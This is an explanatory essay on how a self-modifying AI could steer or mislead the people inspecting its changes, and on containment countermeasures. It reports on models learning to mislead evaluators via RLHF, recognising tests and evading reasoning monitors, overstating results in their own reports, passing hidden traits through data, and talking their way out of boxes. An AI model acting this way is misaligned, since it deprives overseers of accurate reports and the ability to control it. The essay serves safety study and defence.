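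Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas a debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at about the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

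Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the techniques that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate.

Unlike these participants, inspectors have reason to be suspicious, can check claims against the code, and are judging factual questions, such as whether a program deletes a file, rather than political ones. But expertise may protect them less than they expect. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and still 5.4 points among those who knew more.

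Time reduced the AI's effect much more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is some reason to have a second person review important approvals later, after a period without contact with the system. The decline would help little if inspectors talk to the system at every stop, since each conversation could renew the effect.

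The experiment in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is closer to an inspector's work because its participants had to make decisions. Each of 120 people made four decisions with an AI's advice, and in two of them the AI had a hidden goal. In one scenario, a coding assistant tried to get access to the user's whole home folder when it needed much less. When participants had no other help, their decisions matched the AI's hidden goal 65.4% of the time. Some would probably have made the same choice anyway, so the figure overstates the AI's influence.

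Giving the AI a profile of the participant's personality and knowledge did not significantly improve its success rate. The study was small, but it suggests that hiding inspectors' personal details from the AI, as Babcock and colleagues recommended, may matter less than limiting what the AI can tell inspectors.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

The AIs in these experiments had instructions to persuade. A system could also become misleading without such instructions if its training rewarded answers that people approved of. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually by using a second model that predicts their ratings. If people can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both.

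In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested two small models, one that answered questions about long texts and one that wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the outputs, although these were barely more accurate.

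The evaluators also accepted more wrong outputs. For the questions, their false positive rate (the share of wrong answers they judged correct) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward method and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they hadn't become careless.

The programming results are the most relevant to code inspection. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed two simple tests. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator tried. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of a full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's own tests found errors only in the untrained model's program.

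In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on the cause of these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the original study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They did not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

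The percentages therefore shouldn't be used to predict what ordinary RLHF does. But the evaluators did accept more wrong outputs from these models, so the study suggests that a badly designed reward can make errors harder for people to find. The developers of a self-modifying system could design such a reward by accident.

Inspection can have a similar effect even if nobody uses the inspectors' decisions for training. Suppose a system proposes 100 faulty changes, ten of which come with unusually convincing explanations. If inspectors approve 10% of the ordinary ones and 50% of the convincing ones, they let nine ordinary faults and five convincing ones into the system. Faults with convincing explanations make up 10% of those proposed but about 36% of those approved. If the system later learns from its approved changes, misleading explanations will be unusually common in the material it learns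 from.

Wen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting bad behaviour from a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on programs from the RLHF-trained model. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may therefore miss errors that a model has learned to make convincing, so developers should test detectors on both.

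### Test recognition and overstated reports

Inspectors who distrust a system's explanations can test its behaviour instead, but some models can detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card (safety-testing document) for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

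If training penalised mistakes mainly on tasks that looked like tests, a model could learn to be more careful on such tasks without intending to deceive anyone. Its test results would then not show how it behaves the rest of the time, which is what developers want to know. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk is even more serious if the model can recognise those methods.

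A system's reports on its own work can also be unreliable. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

This could also happen without any intent to deceive, for example if a model had learned to write reports from published papers, which tend to describe successes. An inspector with little time reads the report first and uses it to decide which files to examine. If the report describes a failed experiment as a partial success, the inspector may keep a useless change or spend the day on the wrong part of the code. Inspectors should therefore read the test records before the system's own account of them.

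*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes a good way to deal with systems that recognize when they are being tested. People should let the system answer many ordinary questions, rather than special test questions, and then thoroughly check a random sample of the answers. The system can't behave differently on the checked questions, because people choose them only after it has answered.

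If inspectors checked 1,000 random answers and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.3%. However, the method works only for answers that people can check, and it often misses rare failures. A system that gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of passing. Inspectors could apply the same method to code by letting the system submit all its changes and then picking a few to inspect much more deeply. This would give a fair estimate of how often its changes have faults, but one serious fault among the changes they didn't pick could still do great damage.

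### The more a system may say

The second route of influence is through the results that people use. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied it in their work on oracle AI, which Armstrong summarised in his paper on risks and mitigation strategies. An oracle only answers questions, so developers can choose how much it may say. Longer or more detailed answers are more useful, but they also give the oracle more opportunity to persuade people or pass on hidden information.

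If an oracle can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information. A thousand such answers could encode about 200 characters of ordinary text. A probability with three significant figures carries about 10 bits. Armstrong noted that the more detailed answers might still be safer overall if they meant people needed to ask fewer questions.

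A self-modifying system produces far more than this. A 10,000-line change with 40 characters a line takes up about 3.2 million bits, as much as two million three-way answers. Developers can't reduce the code to a few bits, because it is the output they want, but they can restrict the information the system gives inspectors about it. If an automatic checker can verify a change, as in Necula and Lee's work, inspectors may not need the system's explanation.

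Limiting the number of bits also doesn't control what the answers mean. Even an oracle that could only answer "yes" or "no" might steer research if people relied on it to choose their experiments. Armstrong also warned that an oracle could supply useful technology with a harmful feature that nobody could detect, or become so important to the economy that people wouldn't dare switch it off.

The last risk doesn't require the system to plan anything. At a company where AI writes most of the code, rejecting an AI's work for a month would already be very expensive. Inspectors would know this, which would probably make them more reluctant to reject a change they had doubts about.

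Training data generated by a model is especially hard to judge by reading. In 2025, researchers studying "subliminal learning" found that such data can pass on the model's traits to another model, even when people reading the data see no sign of them. If a self-modifying system produces training data for its successor, inspectors could read every line, find nothing wrong and still not know what the successor would learn. They would need to test the successor as well, and using data from another source would be safer.

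A system's results can also reach people who were never supposed to judge them. Babcock and colleagues warned that an action that helps a system escape, such as plugging in a device, may look harmless to someone outside the project. Developers can train a small team of inspectors, but they have much less control over everyone who later uses the system's work.

### Limiting what reaches inspectors

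The published countermeasures mostly reduce how much a system can tell people, or how much depends on any one person. Several would make the system much less useful.

| Measure | What it limits | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few yes-or-no answers, shuffled before anyone sees them | Long messages, and signals in the order of the answers | Removes most of the system's usefulness and can't carry code |
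| No two-way conversation | Arguments that the system adapts to each objection | Inspectors can't ask follow-up questions |
| Limits on length and speed | The number of claims that inspectors have to judge | Slows work, and the system may still be as persuasive as a coached expert |
| A reset after every run | Long-term plans and knowledge of particular inspectors | Conflicts with self-modification, which carries changes forward |
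| The same question to several separated systems | A lie that only one system would tell | Needs more computing power, and similar systems may make the same mistake |
| Several supervisors, with regular drills | Dependence on one person's judgement | Needs more trained staff |
| A second AI that warns people about manipulation | Steering during a conversation | Sometimes turns people against good advice |

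Narrow answers give the strongest protection, but competing companies are unlikely to accept such heavy containment. A ban on open conversation is more realistic. *The AGI Containment Problem* proposed that developers should not allow an untrusted system to hold two-way conversations past some level of intelligence, and that at a higher level they should treat even its logs and performance figures with great care.

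Inspectors of a self-modifying system could fairly easily do without talking to it, since they can read its code and run their own tests. Logs are harder to give up. Babcock and colleagues suggested that tripwires might even need to hide some details of an incident from the people they alert. Hiding them would protect staff from a message planted in the details, but make it harder to work out what went wrong. A reasonable compromise would be for a separate, simple program to write the logs in a fixed format, with little or no free text from the system.

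Babcock and colleagues also wanted developers to keep sensitive information from the system, including books on psychology and negotiation. Developers of language models have mostly given up this option, because they train the models on huge collections of text that cover both subjects. They can still keep the system from learning about its researchers between runs. A self-modifying system would then not be allowed to keep notes on its inspectors, and inspectors could check for such notes whenever they compared two versions of its scaffold.

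The limits on length and speed have the best experimental support. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, these limits reduced the AI's persuasiveness to that of coached debaters, who still changed people's ratings by almost ten points. The limits would also be easy to apply to a self-modifying system, because only its explanations would need to be short. For instance, a developer could allow 200 words of explanation per change and require the system to list every claim that an inspector should check.

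#### Separated inspectors

Having several inspectors helps if they judge separately. Suppose a system could steer any one inspector 65% of the time, roughly the rate in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment. If three inspectors all had to approve a change and judged it independently, the system would succeed about 27% of the time. But inspectors who read the same misleading report are not independent, and if they discussed it before deciding, one persuaded inspector could win over the others. It would be better for one inspector to read the system's explanation and another to see only the code and test results.

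Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game in which the AI player would have to persuade a whole committee, but he didn't have time to run it. The experiment would be useful, especially if the transcripts were published and the inspectors had real code to examine.

Armstrong also proposed separating the AI systems from one another. If several different oracles answer the same question without communicating, a lie works only if they all happen to tell the same one. The method is weaker when the oracles are similar, since two copies of the same model could easily give the same wrong answer without any contact. Developers may also fail to keep the oracles apart, as the isolation problems in OpenAI's training environment show.

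Babcock and colleagues recommended supervision drills. For these, developers might add a known fault to a batch of changes, along with a convincing explanation, to see whether the inspectors noticed. This would measure the error rate of the developers' own staff, which none of the persuasion studies can do. If the drills always used the same kind of fault, though, inspectors would learn to look for that kind and might miss others.

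#### A second AI as adviser

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a "warden", a second model that reads a conversation and privately warns the user of any manipulation it detects. It can't block messages or see the first model's private reasoning. With the warden's advice, the share of decisions that matched the hidden goal fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. The warden was weaker than the model it watched, which is encouraging for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than their tools.

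The warden also made people more suspicious of honest advice. When the AI had no hidden goal, the share of participants who made the appropriate choice fell by 8.6 percentage points. In a hiring scenario, the warden often misclassified ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as steering. The warden's protective effect in that scenario was 19 points, the smallest of the four and not statistically significant.

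For inspection, this tradeoff seems worthwhile, since rejecting a good change usually does less harm than accepting a dangerous one. The remaining 30.4% is far too high for a warden to be the main safeguard. Models can be steered too. In simulations where weaker models replaced the human participants, an AI with a hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. An AI inspector therefore needs some of the same protection as a human one.

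### Systems near human level and far beyond it

Some researchers think none of these measures would contain a system far more capable than people. Armstrong asked readers to imagine an oracle as a committee of extremely intelligent and persuasive people who work together perfectly and at great speed. Most readers can think of a few ways such a committee might talk or trick its way out, and the committee would think of better ones. Yudkowsky argued from the same premise that strengthening the box doesn't help, because "Humans are not secure."

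This argument is difficult to test, since nobody has such a system. It also assumes that persuasive power keeps growing with intelligence, even through a very narrow channel. Babcock and colleagues were more hopeful, and thought that Yampolskiy's proposals for limiting communication could stop even a superintelligence from tricking its operator into doing something dangerous. But a system that can communicate almost nothing is of little use, so this defends confinement in principle more than it offers a practical way to develop a self-modifying system.

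Armstrong still thought boxing was worth doing, because a good physical box would leave persuasion as the main way out. He also thought that a safe oracle would be easier to build than a safe AI that acts on its own. People with completely different political and moral views could agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately, but they would disagree about what an independent AI should try to achieve.

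The case for containment is much stronger for systems near human level. Armstrong thought that testing a system by tempting it with something forbidden could be very useful early in development, but almost useless once the system was intelligent enough to recognise the trap. Drills, separated inspectors and limits on conversation probably lose their usefulness in much the same way. The experiments support this view as far as they go. The AI that beat elite debaters did so mainly by writing more and faster, and a simple limit removed its lead. A future model might be more persuasive within the same 50 words, and developers would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

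"Near human level" can also be misleading, because systems don't reach it in every ability at once. Models available in 2026 were already more persuasive in text than world-champion debaters, although METR considered Anthropic's models low-risk mainly because their capabilities were still limited. Developers would be acting too late if they waited until a system matched people at research to restrict its conversations with inspectors. They should base those restrictions on how persuasive the system is, and measure that separately at each major stop.
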